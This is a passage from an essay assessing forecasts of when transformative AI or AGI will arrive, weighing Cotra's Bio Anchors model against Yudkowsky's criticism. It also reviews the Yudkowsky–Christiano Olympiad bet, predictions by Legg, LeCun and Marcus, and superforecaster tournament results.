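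Yudkowsky expected more shifts of this sort before 2050. He gave "mixture-of-experts", in which each input uses only part of a network, as an example, though he did not predict that it would succeed. Developers have since adopted it widely. He also allowed that AGI might arrive early, by methods much like those of 2021. In that case, he said, Cotra's date would be wrong for some other reason.

### Moravec's forecast and the thirty-year rule

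The fourth premise is about the record of such forecasts. In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec used what was known about the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but AGI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated a figure 2,000 times higher than Moravec's. In about 2006, someone on the internet estimated that all the brains evolution had produced had performed roughly 10⁴³ operations. He thought he had corrected Moravec's mistake by including the computation needed to design a brain as well as to run one. Yudkowsky says Cotra made the same kind of correction when she included the computation needed to train a network.

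Yudkowsky also cites a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that people always forecast human-level AI to be thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was close to 2050. Yudkowsky predicts that two years before AGI arrives, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts it thirty years away.

Moravec's forecast is weaker evidence than this account suggests. When the commenter gwern pointed out that Moravec had expected cheap human-level computing only in the 2020s, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread Moravec. He quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a humanlike computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and took Moravec to be predicting a transformation somewhere between those dates. Kokotajlo found a forecast in *Mind Children* that personal computers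 would match the brain's computing power in 40 years (2028), and an apparent forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years (by 2038). On Christiano's and Kokotajlo's reading, Moravec's forecast has not failed yet and may turn out to be rather good.

The thirty-year rule also fits past forecasts less closely than Yudkowsky suggested. Matthew Barnett, a commenter who had collected past forecasts, fitted a trend to them and found that it matched the rule poorly. The match improved when he arbitrarily dropped every forecast date after 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead.

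The best test is to run the same method again later. When Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors in 2025, the date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034, less than ten years away. Under the rule, it would have been 2055. So forecasts from this family of models do change with evidence, at least evidence about the growth of computation and algorithms.

### Uninformative, or too late

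Yudkowsky claims both that Cotra's method is uninformative and that her dates are too late. In the essay, his OpenPhil character points out that these claims are hard to reconcile. If the calculation has no connection with AGI, nobody can use it to tell whether her dates are too early or too late, but if a network of the kind Cotra described would work, her estimate at least limits how long AGI can take. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and restates his position, saying that we can learn very little from the biological estimate and that he has separate reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

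His main reason is that knowledge usually accumulates, so the least computation known to be enough for building a mind keeps falling. For people who insist on using biology, he suggests imagining a range from the computation of all evolution down to that of a single brain. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to re-create evolution to build a mind. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections, moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain, and later discoveries should move it further. He thinks this approach is still a mistake, though a slightly better one, and says it gives no date.

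Cotra's model already includes this trend, so her dates are too late for this reason only if knowledge grew faster than she assumed. It did, which supports Yudkowsky's view that her dates were too late. It does not support his claim that the method is uninformative, because the method would have given a much earlier date if Cotra had entered the right rate and removed her limit on total improvement.

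Yudkowsky's own forecast is hard to compare with Cotra's because he declined to name a median year in the essay, though he admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. His general advice was to plan on no more than two years' warning.

### Whether the soft upper bound survives

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra did not make, that developers would produce transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to do this, and reasoned that by then somebody would probably have succeeded, by this method or a cheaper one. On this reading, a new paradigm can only bring the date forward, so her estimate is a soft upper bound. Karnofsky himself expected a different route, in which narrow AI systems earn money, attract investment and gradually take on broader work until some combination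 of them automates enough of science. He did not think there would be one decisive training run.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A compute-intensive method sets an upper bound only if it works, and he thought this one probably would not. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected from GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that architecture, combined with decades of work on training methods and data, would probably be enough.

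Progress since then has favoured Karnofsky. Developers have gone well beyond GPT-4 with descendants of the same architecture, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the scaling laws have mostly held. Yudkowsky's suspicion could still be right about the exact architecture, because nobody has trained the network he described, which would need far more computation than anyone has yet used, and recent systems also rely on training methods that GPT-3 did not have. But that would matter less now that developers have found ways to keep improving the architecture.

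The upper bound has survived partly because it is easy to satisfy. A bound in the 2050s is consistent with TAI in 2030 and with TAI in 2050, so it does not help anyone choose which to prepare for. It was more useful to people who thought TAI was nowhere near, and Karnofsky said he mainly wanted to correct their view.

Karnofsky also used the model to cap the probability of TAI by a given date. The upper-bound argument does not support this use, because knowing when an expensive method becomes affordable does not tell anyone how soon a cheaper one will appear. He put the chance of TAI by 2060 at 50 per cent and found it hard to understand estimates above 75 per cent. He had other reasons for his ceiling of 50 per cent for 2036. Training might require tasks so long that the computation would be out of reach, and 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data. He also saw no particular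 reason to expect a new paradigm in that time.

Cotra advised readers to treat her probabilities as a rough central estimate, not purely as an upper bound, because she thought obstacles outside the model might roughly cancel the cheaper routes it left out. But she underestimated algorithmic progress, and faster progress makes TAI affordable sooner. That error leaves the upper bound intact but seriously undermines the central estimate. Anyone who defends Bio Anchors as an upper bound therefore has to give up its 2052 median as a guide to when TAI is most likely to arrive.

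### Alexander's defence and the Fermi argument

In February 2026, Alexander argued that Cotra's framework had worked but that one badly wrong parameter had spoiled its conclusion. He said progress since 2020 had come largely from enormous data centres, and better algorithms had acted as a multiplier on computation, as Cotra had assumed. He saw no discovery of the kind Yudkowsky had expected, which no multiplier could represent, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900.

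He nevertheless thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before the 2050s. Either deep learning would succeed quickly and AGI would come early, or it would need until the 2050s, in which case researchers would probably find something better first. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that deep learning is succeeding quickly, so Yudkowsky's reasoning held even though the new paradigm he expected has not appeared.

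The model also met one of Yudkowsky's challenges. He had said that anyone with a method good enough to produce a date like 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. Cotra made such predictions about spending and hardware prices, and they turned out fairly close. Their success shows that she understood how the supply of computation would grow, but it is not evidence about how much computation TAI requires.

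A critic on LessWrong replied that Alexander had let the model off too lightly, and explained why in terms of Fermi estimation, the practice of estimating an unknown quantity by multiplying and dividing rough guesses. Suppose that an estimate uses five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are five equal steps up or down. Some of them cancel, and the typical distance from the start is √5 steps instead of five. The typical overall error is therefore

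2^√5 ≈ 4.7

If all five errors pointed the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 32.

The critic tried the method on the number of car dealerships in the United States. He guessed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, that salespeople work 2,000 hours a year, and that each dealership has ten of them. These guesses imply 6,000 dealerships, but the true number is about 60,000. Sales take longer than two hours, dealerships have fewer than ten salespeople, and salespeople are not always busy. All three errors lowered the estimate, so they did not cancel out.

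Errors of this kind are still limited. Yudkowsky's main point was that a wholly misconceived term can make the answer wrong by any amount, because the term has nothing to do with the answer. Checking the other terms more carefully will not help. He thought Cotra's comparisons with biology made the same kind of mistake as Kelvin's assumption of a solid Earth.

Bio Anchors can tolerate large errors in its estimate of the computation required, because the supply grows so quickly. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten million, the date moves by about 18 years when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and by only about 7 years at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. A mistaken comparison with the brain would therefore do limited damage to the forecast, as long as some attainable amount of training computation is enough. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds only if no such amount exists or if something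 other than computation determines the date. Six years of steady gains from larger training runs make both possibilities less likely but don't rule them out, because performance can keep improving without reaching the level needed for transformative AI.

### Averaging the anchors

Alexander also defended the model against the criticism that some of its anchors were absurd. He said that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of medium length, would hardly change the result.

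Cotra's weights support his claim. She gave a combined 35 per cent to the anchors that need less computation than the medium-horizon one, and another 35 per cent to the anchors that need more, together with the possibility that none of the anchors is enough. But she chose the weights by her own judgement, so the balance between high and low reflects what she thought likely and is not separate evidence that the middle is right.

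The LessWrong critic objected in particular to the anchor based on evolution. Most of the computation in that anchor comes from tiny worms, and the critic could not see what their nervous systems had to do with the computation needed to invent human intelligence. The critic then imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent growth next year, with a range that runs from the economy vanishing because Christ has returned to it growing a hundred-thousandfold because aliens have shared their technology. These extremes do not change the central forecast, but a prime minister who read the report would lose confidence in the economist.

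The critic admitted that this comparison was exaggerated. Karnofsky had sensibly argued for counting evolution's computation because human engineers can presumably use computation at least as well as blind selection did. That makes evolution's computation a reasonable upper limit. Cotra went further and gave it a 10 per cent chance of being the right comparison, which is harder to justify.

A strange anchor is a reason to check the others but does not show that they are wrong. The more serious problem is that all six of Cotra's anchors take their scale from brains, genomes or evolution, so if biology is a poor guide to what AI needs, they are all wrong. Averaging reduces error when several methods measure the same thing and make different mistakes. It can also represent doubt about which of several hypotheses is true, but only if one of them is roughly right. As Yudkowsky put it in *Biology-Inspired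 AGI Timelines*, doing "a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". Cotra's 10 per cent for "none of these" covers only the possibility that TAI needs more computation than evolution used, and leaves out routes that need little computation and have nothing to do with biology.

### Whether test-time compute was the new paradigm

Alexander and his critic disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's predicted shift had already happened. Around 2024, developers began to rely heavily on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question, for example to reason at length first. The length of the tasks that AI could complete then began to grow faster. Alexander saw this as a bend in one trend. It affected a quantity that Cotra had not modelled, and he thought it was probably too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

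The critic thought it explained a large part of the recent speed-up and was exactly what Yudkowsky had been talking about. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs outside narrow fields.

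The answer depends on what counts as a paradigm shift, and Yudkowsky's essay uses more than one standard. He wrote that even a small shift would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Ordinary algorithmic progress has easily met that standard, since a threefold improvement each year halves costs every seven or eight months. If that is enough to count as a paradigm shift, Yudkowsky's shift and Alexander's wrong parameter are the same event.

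Elsewhere Yudkowsky predicted "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". Test-time compute partly fits this description. The systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, but some of the computation has moved from training to use, and Cotra's formula for training computation has no term for computation during use. Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress would not fully correct this omission, because the benefit of longer reasoning varies from task to task and each answer requires the extra computation again.

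Test-time compute therefore reveals a structural error in Cotra's model, though the error appears modest so far. Yudkowsky had expected her estimates to be "wildly inapplicable" to whatever method first produced AGI. Test-time compute does not support so strong a prediction, because training computation has remained a useful guide to progress since 2024.

### A model that can give 2030 or 2050

In December 2025, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a LessWrong discussion of Open Philanthropy's earlier views on AI. He blamed the foundation more than Cotra because it had sponsored her report and given it prominence, and he said it would have been better to admit ignorance than to publish numbers built on false premises. Others replied that the foundation had directed much of its AI funding at the possibility that AGI would come within a few decades or sooner, when few people took that seriously.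 If so, the 2050s median influenced its spending less than Yudkowsky supposed.

The most useful exchange was with Kokotajlo, who regards his own forecasts as building on Cotra's. He recalled setting each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he found most reasonable and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the model could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo did not admit that his intuition came before his choice of parameters. Kokotajlo replied that he thought the parameters had come first and that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to say how much. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

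Cotra's own alternative settings also gave very different answers. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative assumptions put the median at 2090 and her aggressive ones at 2040, and the chance of TAI by 2036 ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. One participant in the discussion compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. The equation is sound, but it cannot narrow the estimate much until someone measures those factors. Frank Drake's original inputs allowed for anything between a thousand and 100 million civilisations.

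Some of Cotra's inputs have been measured. Data on spending, hardware and algorithms accumulated after 2020, and any forecaster who entered them would have moved to earlier dates, whatever he had believed before. Nobody has been able to measure how much computation TAI requires, the input on which Kokotajlo differed most from Cotra, so his date of 2030 depended more on his judgement than on her model. The model was useful because it helped him see that this judgement mattered most, and it let other people see the value he had chosen and argue with it. But it gives someone with a different judgement no reason to accept his date.

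## How forecasts from first principles have fared

Critics of models like Cotra's usually recommend reasoning directly about how intelligence works. Most of them avoid giving dates, but some have given them, and those predictions can be checked in the same way as the models'.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term event on which their views of AI differed. Yudkowsky expected new ideas to cause sudden jumps in ability, while Christiano expected smoother progress wherever many people were already investing. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days.

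Yudkowsky thought that the theorem-proving programs of the time used odd algorithms, and that one missing idea might be holding them back. The Go program AlphaGo had depended on combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, and he suspected that theorem proving needed something similar. He would not have been surprised if an AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano agreed that developers could make easy gains, since nobody had spent much on the field. But he doubted that those gains would be enough, and put the chance of gold at about 1 per cent for 2024 and below 4 per cent by the end of 2025.

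Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano calculated his probability. When someone mentioned a crowd forecast of about 8 per cent, Yudkowsky said his own was at least 16, and he later explained that he had doubled the crowd's figure because he found it too low. Christiano then read through ten years of past problems. He could imagine a very good program winning gold in two of those years, thought it hard but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold, so he raised his estimate to 8 per cent, but he kept his estimate for solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent.

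Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. They bet credibility, measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in favour of one person's view over the other's. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

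On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model was tested in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold that month. Some people were unsure whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year. Christiano said in a comment preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, and he later confirmed that he had lost. His separate forecast about the hardest problem held up, because neither company's system solved the sixth problem.

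Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at most two to one. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Christiano said that neither had considered the question carefully enough to justify even that large a shift. A forecaster who had been more confident of a gold medal would deserve more credit. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, written in 2023, another forecaster bet on it because he thought reasoning was the main ability in which people were still ahead of AI.

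The result is even weaker evidence about forecasting methods. Christiano had no trend to extrapolate, and he described the bet as a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. Judging which old problems a machine might solve is itself an inside view, so both people in the bet were reasoning informally. The winning system also used a different approach from the theorem provers they had mostly discussed. A commenter who had helped judge a similar competition had explained how specialised solvers could collect points on geometry and equations, but OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that his team had not used a narrow method built for the task (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

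Comparing Christiano and Yudkowsky properly would take many such bets. Christiano calculated that if he gave each of eight events a 4 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12 per cent, his credibility relative to Yudkowsky's would double if none of them happened. They looked for more disagreements but found none that would be settled soon. Some of the events that Yudkowsky thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years, might not happen until shortly before transformative AI arrived.

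Christiano learned more from the result about AI than about whom to trust. He had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's record looks worse when his earlier predictions are included. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) collected several that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet "no later than 2010". He knew of a graph that extrapolated the shrinking size of the materials people could manipulate and reached the atomic scale around 2035. He set it aside because scientists could already move single atoms with new microscopes. He preferred an argument about mechanism to a trend, and his prediction failed, though the trend's date has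 not yet arrived either.

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute wrote that its own AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The same passage called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite itself. Hanson emphasized computing power and accumulated content more, which fits the following years much better. Ben Garfinkel treats the debate as a less clear-cut example than the predictions that gave dates, because nobody has yet built AGI by any route.

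Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky has also disowned the early work, asking readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. Even at the time, he described 2005 as a "target date" that he might meet with a hundred million dollars a year, not as a projection.

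In both early cases, Yudkowsky had a detailed account of how a technology could arrive soon, but he underestimated how many obstacles the account left out. He has disowned those conclusions, and his view of how dangerous AGI would be has changed greatly since he was 20, but neither change shows that his method has improved.

He has since become much more reluctant to name years. In 2021 he called doing so "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and in December 2025 he complained that people traded timelines like astrological signs. He still hints at timing, however. In December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long from there, but he said only that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. That child would start kindergarten around 2028 or 2029. Nobody can score such a forecast, because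 "surprisingly long" and "a fair chance" are compatible with almost any date.

### Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has forecast roughly human-level AGI for nearly the same date for about 25 years. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had expected it in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, the mean was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. He did not change the estimate in 2011.

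He began with a graph of the speeds of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years. Extending the trend gave about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020, which the leading machine reached in 2022. He concluded that hardware would soon stop being the obstacle and that the difficulty lay in finding the right algorithms. For these he relied on neuroscience, where researchers had found that the brain learns from rewards much as some existing algorithms do. They understood much less about the cortex, but he guessed that work on neural networks would supply a substitute within ten years.

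In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg traced his forecast of AGI to a book by Kurzweil he read around 2001. The argument was that computing power and data would both grow exponentially, so algorithms that could use them would become more valuable and researchers would probably find one. During the 2020s, researchers would be able to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg expected this to lead to AGI eventually, and put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent.

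Legg's estimate combines trend extrapolation, an argument about incentives and a threshold taken from biology. That threshold resembles Cotra's lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of only 5 per cent. If AGI arrives by 2028, the forecast's success could not be credited to first-principles reasoning alone.

His forecast has hardly been tested. A log-normal distribution with the mode and mean he gave in 2011 has its median at about 2027, so the chance of AGI arriving by now was nearly even under his forecast. The absence of AGI counts only slightly against him. He also expected that year that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, a single system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. No system had combined all of these abilities by the end of 2019.

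The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI”* reports that Legg now distinguishes two targets in his forecasts. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI also covers achievements such as new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026, Legg disagreed with the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia, who had both announced that AGI was here. He kept his estimate of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* story.

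In a comment on the 2009 post, Shulman asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of an 18-year window when equally well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, though he admitted he might have selected them. He thought cognitive science was too speculative to help. He may have been right about that, but anyone can find agreement by counting only the experts who share their approach.

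### Arguments that language models would fail

Other forecasters have used claims about mechanism to predict that AI would not do something. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table, but he believed no text explained this. He said that however powerful a language model became, "it's never gonna learn about this". By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly. His example had become famous by then, so developers may have trained models on it, but the models could also handle new versions. Text contained much more indirect information about the physical world than he had supposed.

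In 2023 LeCun made a more mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1 per cent, the formula gives an answer of 1,000 tokens a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Yet models now become more accurate by reasoning at great length, as they did when they won gold at the Olympiad. The mathematics is correct, but the formula assumes that a model can never notice and correct a mistake, which is a structural error like Kelvin's.

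The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks pick up statistical patterns without learning to reason reliably. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important ones. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists Schmidt among the few people who foresaw this. Another of Marcus's predictions is still unresolved. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that in 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet after Musk predicted AGI by 2029.

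Optimists have made similar mistakes. Todd expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of a breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027. His March 2025 account of what was driving progress has held up so far, including his claim that developers would keep improving models through longer reasoning and agents, but his numbers were much too low. He forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September.

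Legg's own argument about language models is harder to judge. He told Patel that they mostly imitate and blend their data, and that real creativity requires a search through possibilities. His example was AlphaGo's most famous move, which it found by searching and which human players would rarely have considered. Language models have since made original discoveries in mathematics, but they now explore and reject many lines of reasoning before they answer. Whether he was right depends on whether that counts as search or as more language modelling.

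Arguments of this kind often describe a real weakness in current systems. They fail as forecasts because developers also read them and try to fix the weakness. Legg allowed for this by naming what researchers needed to add, whereas LeCun's "never" could be right only if every future version had the same weakness.

During the Olympiad exchange, Yudkowsky said he had once asked a group of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to. AI passed it in the third year. Yudkowsky concluded that people can rarely rule out an advance more than two years ahead, and that sceptics who keep saying "not for years" will be right until the last few years before it happens. Christiano replied that how far ahead people can safely rule out an advance depends on how long and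 steady the relevant trend has been.

### A paradigm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience to make future AI safe, thinks that AGI will come from a different paradigm than language models. In his account, most of the human brain runs a general-purpose learning algorithm, which older parts of the brain steer with innate rewards. People used this algorithm to invent language, mathematics and science without anyone to copy. Language models get much of their ability from imitating human writing, so he expects them to fall short of such open-ended invention. In 2025 he revived the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which researchers who discover an algorithm more like the brain's may need only modest hardware and little further work to reach and surpass human ability.

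The brain shows that some efficient way of learning exists, which supports part of his case, but researchers might still reach AGI by improving today's systems before they find it. The two sides also interpret the same evidence differently. Legg looked at reward learning in the brain and concluded that researchers working on neural networks were on the right path.

The recent discoveries in mathematics count somewhat against Byrnes's view, because the proofs were not in the training data. A defender could reply that mathematics is unusually favourable, since a computer can check each proof and reward the model for correct ones. The evidence against him would be stronger if systems descended from language models founded a new field of science, or ran a business for years, without people correcting them. A long stall in such work despite much larger training runs would support his view, as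 would a small system that learned unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person.

Byrnes's view also implies that the new paradigm may look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. If so, a lack of visible progress is almost no evidence against it, and he could go on expecting it for decades. He could be proved wrong only if another kind of AI became transformative first.

### Keeping score

A modeller who publishes a spreadsheet provides dozens of numbers that someone can check later, but most people who reason from first principles leave only a few remarks, and their readers choose which to remember. For example, Yudkowsky's admirers cite his remarks on the Olympiad, while his critics cite those on nanotechnology. A long list of predictions does not solve this problem if the forecaster grades it himself. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu questions Kurzweil's often-repeated claim to be 86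 per cent accurate. That figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two.

A forecast with a deadline and a probability can be checked only if people can agree on whether it came true. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* argues that long tasks are harder for neural networks, partly because training on them takes more computation and yields less data. From this and general intuition, it predicts with over 50 per cent confidence that networks will have human-level awareness of their own situation by the end of 2025. That deadline has passed, but there is no agreed test for such awareness.

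Defenders of the method say that much of what an expert understands is tacit. An expert's intuition can draw on everything they have seen, including things a formal model leaves out and reasons to doubt the model. Geologists, for example, rightly rejected Kelvin's estimate of 20 million years. But they could check their intuitions against the rocks, and nobody has yet seen AGI arrive. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as thezvi paraphrases him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, averages over his 15 years of experience and feels that capable agents are about a decade away. Legg has at least as much experience and expects minimal AGI much sooner. Someone without their knowledge cannot tell which intuition to trust.

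The other defence is that timing is hard to predict, so a forecaster is right to decline to give a date. The Olympiad offers some support for this. Christiano had said beforehand that losing would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow and that the future was harder to predict than he thought. Yudkowsky did better because he left more room for surprise, although he didn't know how the surprise would come about.

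But someone who believes that timing is hard to predict should give substantial probability both to AGI within a few years and to AGI decades away. He should distrust anyone, including himself, who hints that today's children will not live to adulthood. He can also write down his probabilities. If he gives each of a hundred different events a 16 per cent chance and about 16 of them happen, he will have shown that he knows how uncertain to be, which none of these forecasters has yet done.

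## The judgement of experts and superforecasters

Several organisations have asked hundreds or thousands of people questions about AI with specific dates, so anyone can score the answers without relying on what admirers or critics remember. The respondents include AI researchers and superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions about world events. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust it in small steps.

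### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

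Both groups underestimated AI. Four of the questions asked how well it would do on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
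| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such surprise would mean little, but four out of four are harder to put down to chance. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models lifted all four results, so one surprise about the speed of progress could explain them all. The results are good evidence that both groups misjudged that speed, but much weaker evidence about how often they are wrong in general.

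Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Both groups overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

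Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

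That comparison pools AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the AI benchmarks alone, the no-change rule must have done badly, because it would have given almost no chance to scores so far above those of 2022. Extending the trend would have been more promising, but MATH and MMLU had only a year or two of earlier results. Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs shows that errors become wide when a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it. The Olympiad had no trend to extend, because no AI had won a medal in any previous year.

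The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between participants' scores and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This was a weak test, since most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI and the participants' scores did not differ much. Even so, nobody can currently cite the tournament's best forecasters in support of a particular view of risk this century. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

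### The expert panel's dates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why. The panel also includes superforecasters. The survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included a question about AGI with unusually exact conditions.

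For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

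The median expert put the probability at 80 per cent and the year at 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. The 2050 date assumes that the event happens at all, a condition the institute's headline leaves out. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. The forecasts are also for when a majority opinion will form, which could be years after the technology arrives.

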